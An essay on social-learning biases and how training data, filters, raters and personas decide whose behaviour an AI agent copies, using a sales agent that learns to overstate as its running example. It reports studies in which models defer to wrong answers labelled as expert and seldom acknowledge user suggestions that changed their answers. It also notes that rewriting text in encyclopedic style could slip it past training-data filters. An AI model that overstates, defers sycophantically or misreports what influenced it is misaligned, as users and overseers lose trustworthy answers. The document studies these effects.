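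Prestige also transfers poorly from one area to another. Chudek and colleagues (2012) showed four-year-olds two women, one of whom had two bystanders watching her. The children copied that woman's choices more often, but in one study they did so only for objects, not for food or drink. Brand and Mesoudi (2019) gave a task to members of existing community groups. Each group then chose a representative for a bonus round, and the choice tracked performance on the task rather than prestige in the group.

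Chellappoo also asks whether the theory explains anything that ordinary reasoning doesn't. Henrich and Henrich (2010) attributed a Fijian taboo on eating certain toxic fish during pregnancy partly to women learning from respected "wise women". Chellappoo compares this to a pregnant woman in Cambridge who asks her mother, her doctor and the health service's website what to avoid, and stops eating brie. Ordinary reasoning can explain why she trusts her doctor, without any special bias. Chellappoo argues that prestige bias would add to the explanation only if people copied prestigious people automatically, even where prestige was a poor guide to skill.

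In a study by McGuigan (2013), children copied pointless actions more often from high-status adults, but a later study found no such difference. Reddit users rank social influence low among their reasons for upvoting a post, but in another experiment, artificially added votes attracted more votes.

Defenders of prestige bias had narrowed their claim before Chellappoo's paper appeared. In a 2019 review, Jiménez and Mesoudi accepted that the evidence was mixed. They suggested that people use prestige when their group values the skill, the task is relevant and difficult, knowledge varies widely and prestige closely tracks success. Chellappoo replies that this narrower claim fits the data better but gives up the general rule of thumb that made the theory distinctive.

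What a learner will pick up depends heavily on whether people stop copying when prestige no longer tracks skill, and on whether they copy the whole person or only the useful part. Whether the copying is conscious matters little. If trainees copy only the admired salesperson's product knowledge, they won't pick up the overstatement. But people don't reliably separate useful habits from the rest. Chellappoo notes that fans copy the clothes of the American football player Odell Beckham Jr. with no intention of playing football. Dressing like him is a good example of a hitchhiking trait, though she offers it as a problem for the theory, since copying the useless part would not have helped anyone's ancestors.

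### Biases among chess players

Laboratory tasks last an hour or two and rarely involve anyone's reputation. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) studied 3.45 million games played between 1971 and 2019 by people with master-level ratings. In their baseline, players pick moves at random from the previous year's games. They estimated how actual choices in three openings departed from this baseline.

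Chess players showed anti-conformity in the Queen's Pawn opening. They chose each of the two main replies more often than the baseline predicted when that reply had been rare the year before, and less often when it had been common. The effect was small, at most 1.9 percentage points for one of these replies. In the Caro-Kann opening, players gradually abandoned an exchange of pawns that often led to defeat, which suggests success bias. In the Najdorf opening, the pawn move h3 became popular, and its spread was associated with how often the top 50 players won with it.

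Lappo and colleagues call the spread of h3 prestige bias. Under the definitions used here it is at least partly success bias, since the cue was how often elite players won with the move, not simply how often they played it. They also acknowledge that a player might see h3 win at a top tournament, study it with a chess program and adopt it because the program rates it highly. With their model, they can't distinguish this from copying the winner.

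Players showed no significant success bias for many other moves. The result of a chess game depends on every move, so it is weak evidence of how good the opening was. The same is true of a sales call, where one promise is a small part of what decides the outcome.

The anti-conformity probably comes from competition. Opponents prepare for popular moves, so an unusual one can surprise them. An earlier study of about 31,000 games of Go found that players instead favoured a common first move and showed strong success bias. Lappo and colleagues suggest that strong computer programs reached chess much earlier and made preparation more effective there. If they are right, the tools players use to prepare can lead to conformity in one board game and anti-conformity in another.

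### Copying people who want the same things

Copying successful or prestigious people helps a learner only if they share the learner's goals. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) tested whether people consider this when choosing whom to copy. A reward function assigns points to outcomes, so two people with the same reward function have the same goals.

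In one experiment, 150 adults in the UK played a game on a grid. They earned points by moving to coloured gems and lost a point for each step. Each participant received one of two sets of gem values. Before each level, participants watched recordings of simulated agents collecting gems. One agent had the participant's values and the other had different ones, and both always took the best route to the gem they preferred. Participants had to work out from these choices which agent shared their goals.

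The researchers next hid the gems' locations from 72 participants, who knew what each colour was worth but could see only the squares near them and the direction each agent had taken. In each of two levels, 63 of the 72 (87.5%) took a path closer to that of the agent that shared their goals. The next two levels showed all the gems, but in new colours of unknown value. Participants could only guess that an agent that had shared their tastes before would share them again. Most still followed that agent, though fewer than before.

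The other 78 participants had to make a harder inference. They watched the two original agents and two new ones choose among new gems, and could notice that each new agent made the same choices as one of the originals. The original agents then disappeared, and participants had to choose between gems of unknown value with only the new agents to follow. About two thirds followed the new agent whose choices had matched those of the agent that shared their goals, but in the last level the proportion was indistinguishable from chance.

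These results convert easily into the terms of the model. If z is 1 for the agent with the participant's goals and 0 for the other, the ratio of followers gives the ratio of the two weights, and its natural logarithm gives b:

| What the participant had to do without | Followed the agent with matching goals | Ratio of weights | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the gems (same result in both levels) | 63 of 72 | 7.0 | 1.95 |
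| Value of the gems, first level | 50 of 72 | 2.3 | 0.82 |
| Value of the gems, second level | 55 of 72 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| Value of the gems and any familiar agent, first level | 52 of 78 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Value of the gems and any familiar agent, second level | 41 of 78 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

The values of b are averages over people who behaved very differently. When asked to explain their choices, 53 participants mentioned acting at random, and only 16 of the 78 who met new agents said they had used the resemblance between new and old agents. A participant who understood the task probably had a much higher b than the table shows. The drop in the last level may also reflect some participants' curiosity about the gem they had passed up the time before.

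A more serious doubt is that participants may have thought both agents wanted the same gems and one was better at getting them, in which case even the 87.5% would reflect success bias. Taylor-Davies and colleagues told participants that the agents were equally capable, but accept that a future experiment should separate the two explanations properly.

Copying people with the same goals leads to good behavior only if those goals are good. This rule would lead a sales trainee to copy honest salespeople if the trainee wants to treat customers fairly, but dishonest ones if the trainee wants to earn the monthly bonus by any means.

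### Copying or rebuilding

All these studies assume that behaviour passes between people more or less intact. Followers of cultural attractor theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed, think this is often wrong. In their view, learners see part of what someone does, guess its purpose and rebuild the behaviour from what they already know. Stories and habits therefore drift towards forms that people find natural or easy to remember, no matter who demonstrated them.

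The objection begins with the difficulty of defining a copy. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, discuss an example from Lewens and Buskell in which Andrew sings a line of a song and Tim tries to copy him. It's unclear whether Tim has to reproduce the melody, the key, the words or the feeling. Biologists can compare genes to settle such a question, but culture has no equivalent unit. Nichols and colleagues report that researchers measure the accuracy of copying in ways that often give incompatible results.

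Whether a sales trainee has copied a seller accurately can depend on whether the unit compared is the wording or the claim. Suppose a top seller truthfully says, "Most of our customers earn back the cost within a year." A trainee remembers the point and tells the next customer, "You'll earn back the cost within a year." The wording is a fairly good copy, but the claim is an overstatement that no demonstrator made. The weighted sum predicts no overstatement here unless it includes an extra term for what the learner contributes, like the one De Marzo and colleagues needed for the agents on the wiki.

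This is a good reason to measure what learners add, but the choice of demonstrator can still matter. In the farming and gem games, people chose between a few fixed options, so they had almost nothing to rebuild, and whom they watched clearly affected what they did. It is harder to say how much of this effect carries over to open-ended behaviour such as conversation. Nichols and colleagues question both camps, asking whether copying models neglect coercion and institutions, and whether attractor theory overstates individuals' power to change what they pass on.

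*Beyond social learning* (2021) goes further in this criticism and argues that the focus on learning from others distracts researchers from other causes of cultural change. For example, paying commission only on closed deals could lead every salesperson to exaggerate, even if none of them copied a colleague.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Success bias has the best support of the biases discussed here. It appears in farming games, perceptual tasks and some chess openings, and in the wild capuchins that favoured quick ways of opening fruit. Learners must be able to see others' results or infer them from behaviour. Conformity is also real, but its strength and even its direction depend on the task, so an f of about 2 is a reasonable first guess only for factual choices with no reward for standing out. The evidence on shared goals comes mainly from one experiment, which found a large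 effect that weakened as the situation became less familiar. No study here gives a value of b for prestige that could be used elsewhere, so a cautious forecaster would start at zero and check how much a higher value changes the prediction.

A developer would have to establish that an AI agent can detect the cue before applying any of these numbers to it. The students in the farming game saw yields next to crops. An agent trained on sales transcripts that don't record which calls ended in a sale has little basis for success bias, unless the conversations reveal the outcome.

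The agent would also have to choose for itself whether to copy a demonstrator. Participants in these experiments could ignore a demonstrator, and did so when they were confident or when the demonstrator performed badly. Plain behaviour cloning does not include this choice. A language model might still favour successful or respected people when it reads about them, but finding out would require tests on the model itself.

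Finally, the demonstrators would have to face the same task as the learner. In *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022) note that conformity helps a learner when the people it watches have the same task, but harms it when their task is different. For example, an agent that answers existing customers' questions can go wrong by copying what most salespeople do, even if they are right about how to sell.

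The results from human experiments apply more directly to the managers who pick calls for the training set, because these managers see sales figures next to names, much as the students saw yields next to crops.

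## Finding where training decides whose behaviour counts

By the time a company fine-tunes a language model on its sales calls, the model's developers have already decided which web pages to keep, which to repeat and whose ratings to follow. Each decision gave some people's behaviour more weight than others', usually without anyone naming those people.

### Shares of the data

In plain behaviour cloning, each person's weight is their share of the data. A salesperson who made 5,000 of the company's 20,000 recordings has a weight of 25%.

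The company should count in the units that the training program uses, which for a language model are tokens rather than calls. If those 5,000 calls are twice as long as everyone else's, the salesperson's weight is 10,000/25,000, or 40%. Repetition also increases the weight. If all calls are equally long but the program trains on these 5,000 three times and the rest once, the weight is 15,000/30,000, or 50%.

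The share also varies with the situation. If customers ask about offline use in 400 calls and this salesperson took 300 of them, the salesperson's weight on that question is 75%, whatever their share of the whole dataset.

Nobody can do this calculation for the web text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because few pages come with a reliable record of who wrote them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the origins of such data "often complex, layered, and opaque". Developers therefore set people's weights indirectly, through rules about pages.

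### Filters that select people

OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2 (2019) from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. This is prestige bias with a second-order cue, because it selected pages that other people had approved of. The voters were unrepresentative of the public. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) note in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that about 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In a public replica of the GPT-2 data, 1% of the 311,000 websites supplied 75% of the documents, and large British and American news outlets supplied the most.

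OpenAI added a quality filter for GPT-3. Its developers trained a classifier, a small program that sorts texts into classes, to distinguish books, Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages. The more a page's wording resembled the first group, whose writers the developers had already chosen, the more likely it was to enter the training data.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to get high scores. The filter responded to topic and style, and had no information about house prices or degrees. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points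 lower than those that didn't. The schools weren't a random sample, and a newspaper's postcode is only a rough guide to a student writer's background.

The filter's scores also did not match ratings of how factual news sources are. For anyone worried about overstatement, this may matter more than the skew towards wealthy areas, because a filter that scores wording will let through a false claim written like a newspaper article.

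Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, got closer to individual authors. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. One filter was a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, which checks such things as length, repetition and the number of symbols. It removed some groups' pages far more often than others:

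| | Among the least removed | Among the most removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law (19%) | Women's fashion (47%) |
| Occupation or role | Counsellors (16%) | Jewellery designers (42%) |
| Region | Northern Europe (26%) | Eastern Asia (31%) |

The rules mention none of these groups. Lucy and colleagues looked at pages from fashion sites and online shops that did badly on a different kind of filter, which checks for English. They found many lists of product names that had probably accompanied pictures. A jewellery designer who presents her work mostly in pictures has less influence on a model that learns only from text.

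### What filters do in 2025 and 2026

Older filters mostly determined whether a page was included, while newer ones also determine how often it appears. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this process in detail. The developers first removed duplicates, which made up 67% of the web documents at that stage. As a result, a text that a thousand sites had copied counted only once and no longer got extra weight for its popularity. The developers then scored the remaining pages for quality and repeated the best ones, which weighted pages unequally again, this time by quality.

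The report's example drops the bottom 40% of web text and includes the top 5% seven times. If everything in between appeared once, the top 5% would supply 35/90 of the training text, or 39%. The example curve rises gradually, so the true share would be lower, but a weight of seven is still larger than the weight of five that nearly doubled the sales agent's rate of overstatement.

A classifier again produced the score. Its examples of good text were synthetic instructions, conversations with chatbots and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The developers were following an earlier filter, DCLM, which used the forum answers with the most votes, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Reddit votes therefore still influence whose writing counts. A web author's writing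 now counts for more if it sounds like a popular explainer or a chatbot, even if no Reddit user has seen the page.

Such a filter can give heavy weight to unexpected demonstrators, such as people who write exam questions. *Gaperon* (2025) found that the DCLM classifier ranked every question it checked from two well-known AI tests in the top 5% of web text. Keeping only that 5% would make each of those questions about 20 times as likely to appear in training.

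More recently, developers have written down what they mean by quality and asked a language model to apply that definition. The company Reflection did this for Beam, a model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A language model with a handwritten prompt labelled several hundred thousand pages as good or bad, and the developers trained a small classifier on the labels. They kept the best 45% of English web text and repeated the top of it about twice. When the same code file appeared in several projects, they kept the copy from the most popular one, judged by stars and forks, which are signs of approval and reuse by other programmers. Because the copies are identical, this rule affects who gets the credit more than what the model learns.

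Developers disagree widely about quality. Reflection tested two popular filters, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of deliberately tricky pages that its staff had judged good or bad. The test measures how often a filter ranks a good page above a bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. DCLM scored 0.65, FineWeb-Edu 0.52 and Reflection's own classifier 0.91. On another set of about 100 pages, DCLM's ranking barely correlated with that of Reflection's AI judge. Reflection's idea of quality was the standard, so these results don't prove that its filter is better. But when filters disagree this much, an author's writing may influence one company's model far more than another's.

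The FineWeb-Edu filter is meant to find educational pages. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Scores rose under all three filters they tried, and between 5% and 7% of pages passed only after the rewrite. Encyclopedic style is a first-order cue that is easy to fake, like a title or a confident voice among people. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone with an agenda could use it to get text into a model's training data.

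Developers usually judge a filter by how capable the resulting model is. Reflection chose filters that let a model reach the same accuracy in predicting text with less computing. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and used their test results to choose a mixture. When the team changed the tests to emphasise mathematics, coding or answering questions, the best mixture changed too. This resembles success bias, except that developers measure the learner's success rather than the demonstrator's. It selects for competence, and conduct affects the choice of data only if someone adds it as a criterion.

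*RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of text from German academic websites, ranks each document by a published formula with seven parts. One part, which counts double, measures how free the text is from marketing, but none measures whether its claims are true. A model trained mainly on the top-ranked documents would probably use less advertising language when working for the sales company, and so add less overstatement of its own.

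Filters meant to remove offensive text affect the people a text describes as well as its author. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. Among these sentences, a list of sexual terms caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students who read a sample would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text.

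### Writers, raters and AI judges

After pretraining, developers choose people more deliberately. Hired demonstrators write good replies to sample requests, and each demonstrator's weight is again their share of the examples. Raters compare the model's replies. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and screened them partly by how often their judgements matched its researchers' own. This screening keeps out careless raters, but it also selects people who share the researchers' tastes.

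Training turns raters' preferences into model weights in two steps. First, the developer fits a scoring function, usually one in which the odds that a rater prefers reply A to reply B equal exp(score of A − score of B). Suppose raters choose an overstated sales reply over an accurate one in 12 of every 17 comparisons. The odds are 12/5 = 2.4, so the overstated reply scores ln 2.4, or about 0.88, higher than the accurate one.

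Then reinforcement learning trains the model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is

new odds of overstating = old odds × exp(difference in scores / β)

An agent that overstates 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. With β = 1, the new odds are 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6, a rate of 38%, which is the same rate that success bias produced. With β = 0.5 the rate is 59%, and with β = 2 it is 28%. The raters and their opinions are the same in all three cases, so an engineer who changes β changes how much those opinions count.

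Developers now use AI models for much of this rating. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in December 2022, a model compares replies using a written list of principles. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* reports that the list Anthropic published in 2023 drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the company's own research. The people who wrote those documents therefore influenced the trained model's behaviour, as did everyone whose writing had shaped the rating model.

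Reflection tested its AI judge of web pages on tricky pages that its staff had labelled. The judge's agreement with the labels was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A judge can still be wrong in a consistent direction on other material. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to score 100 pages by the written criteria behind FineWeb-Edu, the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than an AI model's, on a scale of about five points. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the usual gap may be smaller.

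In some later training, nobody demonstrates the answer. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning. When a program can check an attempt, as in coding or mathematics, the influential people are those who wrote the task and the check. The agent can still learn human behaviour if it can watch someone else at work and finds that copying them earns more reward.

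### When copying pays

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this happens. Their agents moved around a grid with three goals that looked alike and had to be visited repeatedly in a hidden order. An agent earned one point for its first goal and for each later goal in the right order, and lost 1.5 points for a wrong one. Skilled agents shared the grid, but novices got no reward for copying them.

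The novices didn't learn to rely on the experts when mistakes carried no penalty. Penalties alone weren't enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour in proportion to the reward that followed it. If a novice receives no reward while an expert walks the whole route, every adjustment is multiplied by zero, so the novice learns nothing from watching. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the novices to predict what they would see next, which they could do well only by anticipating what the expert would do.

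With that addition, most of the novices scored higher than the experts. They waited while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties for mistakes, then followed once the order was clear. In a new maze with a new expert, they followed that expert too, while agents trained by imitation learning did poorly. The novices also came to depend on experts. When one novice trained only alongside experts, its score without them began to fall after about 500,000 episodes. When the researchers instead had the same novice do three quarters of its training alone from that point on, it could still manage alone.

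Every agent on the grid also changed colour from red to blue as it collected rewards. Ndousse and colleagues call this a prestige cue, but under the definitions used here it is a success cue because it tracks results. The colours were present throughout the main comparisons, so those comparisons don't show whether novices used the colours or just watched where the experts went.

DeepMind's *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, published in a journal in 2023 as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, used a similar game in a three-dimensional world. The agents again learned from reward while also being trained to make predictions, this time of the other player's position. The researchers made the expert disappear partway through some episodes, so that agents earned more reward if they remembered the route. The trained agents could follow a human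 player and repeat the route after the player had gone, although their training had included no humans.

These experiments show how an agent can learn to copy, but they show much less about how it chooses whom to copy. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) still gives its learners an expert to watch. Ndousse and colleagues list three open problems, all of which are present on a sales floor: experts whose goals differ from the learner's, several experts with different strategies, and experts whose performance the learner can't see. One finding does carry over to such settings. A developer who increases the penalty for errors also gives an agent more reason to follow others, and a list of approved demonstrators won't show whom it follows.

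### Many authors in one model

A language model meets the problem of choosing between people much earlier, in pretraining. To predict the next words of a physics textbook, an angry forum post and a sales brochure, it has to distinguish the kinds of people who write them. If k stands for a kind of author, x for the text so far and y for the continuation, then

P(y | x) = sum over k of P(k | x) P(y | x, k)

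P(k | x) is the probability that the text so far, x, comes from author type k, and P(y | x, k) is the probability that such an author would continue with y. This is the weighted sum from the earlier model of copying, except that the weights, P(k | x), now depend on the context, so they can change from one sentence to the next without any training.

Suppose a model gives a 10% probability that the next reply comes from an expert on the product, and 90% that it comes from an ordinary salesperson. Then it reads a cue, such as a precise technical question, that is 20 times likelier in an expert's conversations. The odds of an expert go from 1:9 to 20:9, and the probability becomes 20/29, or 69%. If experts overstate 5% of the time and ordinary salespeople 25%, the predicted rate of overstatement falls from 23% to 11%. A cue that suggests an advertisement would have pushed it the other way. (How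 finished models respond to such cues in tests is a matter for the next section.)

The model need not contain a program that computes this sum. *R²A* (2026) uses nearly the same equation, splitting a model's behaviour into which persona is selected and how that persona acts, and notes that the two need not be separate parts of the system. Such an author type is usually called a "persona", which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as whatever stays constant across one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona.

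On this account, later training mostly changes how much weight the model gives to personas it already has. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to. Each training example works like the cue above, making the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have done.

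Some evidence for this comes from inside the models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions taken from early in pretraining could still push the finished model towards or away from those traits. But Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also raises the worry that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit unintended values from those fragments.

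For the sales company, this means that fine-tuning on a call with an overstated remark can also make the model more likely to do the other things pushy salespeople do, if a pushy salesperson is much more likely than a careful one to make that remark.

### Whether only the curators choose

A sceptic could say that none of this is a transmission bias in the learner. A salesperson chooses which colleague to copy, but a cloned model reproduces whatever behaviour is in the data its curators assembled. The idealised proof in *Transcendence* gives this objection some support, because its learner averages its demonstrators, so any unequal weights must come from the data.

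*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested something close to this claim. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, Kimi-K2.6, on 8,000 short stories about one person helping another. The helper was kind and useful in half the stories and dismissive in the other half. Each type of helper had a pointless habit. When told not to do something, the kind ones began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the habits swapped, in case one was easier to learn. They then talked to the model as ordinary users would and told it not to do something.

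The two types had equal shares of the data, so the sceptic should expect equal influence. The model instead took up the kind helpers' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helpers' in about 10%. The researchers call this an affinity effect, and it is a clear case of similarity bias. In a similar experiment with GPT-4.1, the helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas. The ratio of the two rates gives a rough value of b, as it did for the people who followed agents through the gem game:

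| Characters compared, with equal shares of the data | How often the model showed each one's habit | Ratio | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and dismissive helpers | 50% and 10% | 5 | 1.6 |
| Polite helpers and polite people seeking help | 30% and 20% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Helpers from elite and other universities | 49.6% and 21.7% | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The sceptic can reasonably reply to the first row that curators had already trained the model to be kind and useful, so they indirectly chose its affinity for kind characters. To test this, the researchers took a model that had only been pretrained, fine-tuned it on the same stories, and then used sample dialogues to make it act like either a helpful assistant or a dismissive one. Each version mostly took up the habits of the characters it resembled, so the effect does not depend on assistant training.

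Which habit appears depends on the active persona, as the mixture equation would predict. When the researchers instructed the original fine-tuned model to be dismissive, the crows became more common than the bees, so the model had learned both habits. This dependence on context also makes the result consistent with the proof, which concerns a learner in the same situations it was trained on. In a new story, both habits would be equally correct. An ordinary chat is a different situation, and equal shares of the data do not determine which habit appears there.

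The university result is harder to trace to a curator, since it seems unlikely that anyone meant to make an assistant resemble Yale graduates more than Middle Tennessee State graduates. *Story Imprinting* suggests that pretraining and later training together left the model with an Assistant that resembles Yale graduates more. Prestige is a rival explanation, but the researchers doubt it because earlier experiments found that a source's credibility had little effect on whether a model came to believe a claim. However, those experiments did not set two kinds of source against each other.

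The stories are also artificial. Each one mentions the university five to eight times, the habits are deliberately silly, and a few thousand stories contain very little text compared with a pretraining dataset. Writing a story about two humans on request reveals little about a model's own character, yet the Assistant changed anyway. The researchers say this may conflict with the persona account of Marks and colleagues.

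The sceptic is probably right that a model's biases come from data and training that people chose. But curators can't infer those biases from the choices they remember making. A company that trains an agent on equal shares of recordings from honest and dishonest salespeople may still get an agent that leans towards one group. If the salespeople who overstate are also the warmest and most helpful on the phone, the agent could well lean towards them.

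## Testing whom a trained model follows

A company that can't infer its agent's biases from the training data can still measure some of them after training. The simplest way is to show the agent the same opinion several times, changing only the description of the person who holds it.

### The label-swap test

For the sales agent, the tester starts with a list of questions with known answers, such as whether the product works offline. The tester asks each question on its own and records the answer, then asks it again in two versions, one saying that "a colleague" gave the opposite answer and the other saying that "the company's top seller" did. The two prompts are otherwise identical. The tester counts how often the agent drops its first answer in each version, and the difference between the two counts is the effect of the label.

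Language models usually draw their replies at random, so some answers change even when the question is the same. The tester also needs to repeat each question exactly, with no opinion added, to measure this variation. Suppose the agent changes 20 of 1,000 answers on an exact repeat, 40 when a colleague disagrees and 90 when the top seller disagrees. Of the 9% of answers that change when the top seller disagrees, random variation accounts for 2 percentage points, disagreement itself for another 2, and the top seller's label for 5.

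The tester should compare answers one by one, because a total score can hide changes in individual answers. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave GPT-4o the same 50 reasoning questions twice, changing only the identifiers of the answer options. It scored 39 each time, but 11 of its answers were different. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. When the questions were repeated with the same identifiers, four answers changed.

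Asking an agent whom it followed can't replace counting how often it followed each person. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a user's suggestion had clearly changed a model's answer, meaning that the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion and at most once in four tries when it didn't. Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of these cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71%, but it also credited the user in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

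Asking the agent to rate an opinion can also mislead. Satla and Nagaraj told models that a proposed answer was either their own or another model's. The models rated the same text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own. But the models in a matched test corrected wrong answers every time under either label.

The opinion has to stay identical because models respond strongly to what a source says as well as to who says it. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) found that five models changed their answers 13 to 36 percentage points more often when an expert's disagreement included a short argument. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the amount of filler text in the prompts also varied. If the top seller argued for the opinion and the colleague only stated it, the result would mix content bias with prestige bias.

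In their cleanest comparison, Tang and Lin attributed the same argument, word for word, to either an anonymous assistant or a specialist, changing only the sentence that described the source. Labeling the source a specialist raised the rate of changed answers by 4.8 points in GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Following a label and learning from a person

The label-swap test works for the emails, notes and web pages that an agent reads after deployment, but it doesn't measure whose behaviour the agent learned in training.

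The label "top seller" can change an agent's reply only while it remains in the text the agent is reading. Fine-tuning changes the agent itself, and plain behaviour cloning learns from top sellers and trainees in the same way. The transcripts may not even say who is speaking. An agent could defer to top sellers in every label-swap test and still have learned most of its habits from the trainees who supplied most of the calls. An agent trained only on top sellers' calls may not respond to the label at all.

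The test is also limited to whether the agent accepts claims, such as that the product works offline. An agent that learns from a person can pick up a tone of voice, a catchphrase or a tendency to exaggerate, but these are not claims, so the test does not measure them.

To find out what effect a label has in training, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same remarks, with the speakers' labels swapped for the second copy. *Story Imprinting* did something similar by swapping whether the bees or the crows were the kind helpers, with the other animals being dismissive. This training comparison takes two training runs, while a label-swap test takes a few thousand prompts.

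Some evidence does connect the two kinds of influence. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) recorded a model's internal activity while it processed unlabeled correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student. They then subtracted the difference between the two patterns from the model's activity while it answered other questions. This made the model less likely to follow wrong answers attributed to an expert. The model may therefore represent an expert's title and writing style in overlapping ways. If so, deleting job titles from the sales transcripts would remove only part of the cue.

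### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) and ETHICS (moral judgement). They added a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". In other versions, the nine were friends or other language models. A random draw decided whether the group was right, so its answers carried no information about the correct answer.

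When nine experts all gave the same wrong answer to a BoolQ question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time. When the nine were other language models, the rate was 16.0%. Friends influenced the models about as much as other language models did, with a difference of at most two percentage points in any collection.

These rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway. On their own, they got 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong, and on a yes-or-no question every mistake matches the wrong group's answer. So nine language models added only about 5 percentage points to the error rate, and nine experts added about 25.

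The results also give a rough value of b, the sensitivity to a cue. Treat the group as one demonstrator and the model's own judgement as another. The odds that the model follows the group are then the group's weight divided by the weight of its own judgement. Changing the label from "LLMs" to "experts" multiplies those odds by exp(b):

| Collection | Gave the wrong answer of nine experts | Gave the wrong answer of nine language models | Ratio of odds | b |
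|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The three values are close even though the questions are very different. A forecaster could reasonably start from b = 1 for the word "expert" in a prompt, at least for models of this generation.

In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers, so one of them always agreed with the tested model's unaided answer. On BoolQ, 7.1% of answers changed, and 91.2% of those changes were to the human expert's answer. The tested models therefore changed their answers about 13% of the time when the expert disagreed with them, and about 1% when the other language model did. When a friend replaced the expert, the figures were about 3% and 5%. The models followed expertise and had no general preference for humans.

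Models also respond to degrees of expertise. Mammen and colleagues gave 11 fairly small open models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying that a certain person thought the answer was X. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% right unaided. A wrong answer attributed to a first-year medical student lowered that score by 1.9 percentage points, a third-year student's by 3.3, a chief resident's by 9.3 and a board-certified physician's by 35.6. A right answer attributed to the physician raised the score by 38.1 points.

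Not every model followed this pattern. On the algebra problems, Llama 3.1 8B responded to a wrong answer in nearly the same way whatever the academic rank of its source. Wrong answers even raised the score of Qwen 2.5 14B, though they helped less as the rank rose. The test method probably explains this increase. Mammen and colleagues took each answer straight from the model's probabilities for the answer letters, without letting it work through the problem, and several models did little better than guessing. Their finding that reasoning models are no more resistant than others is also weak, because those models had no chance to reason.

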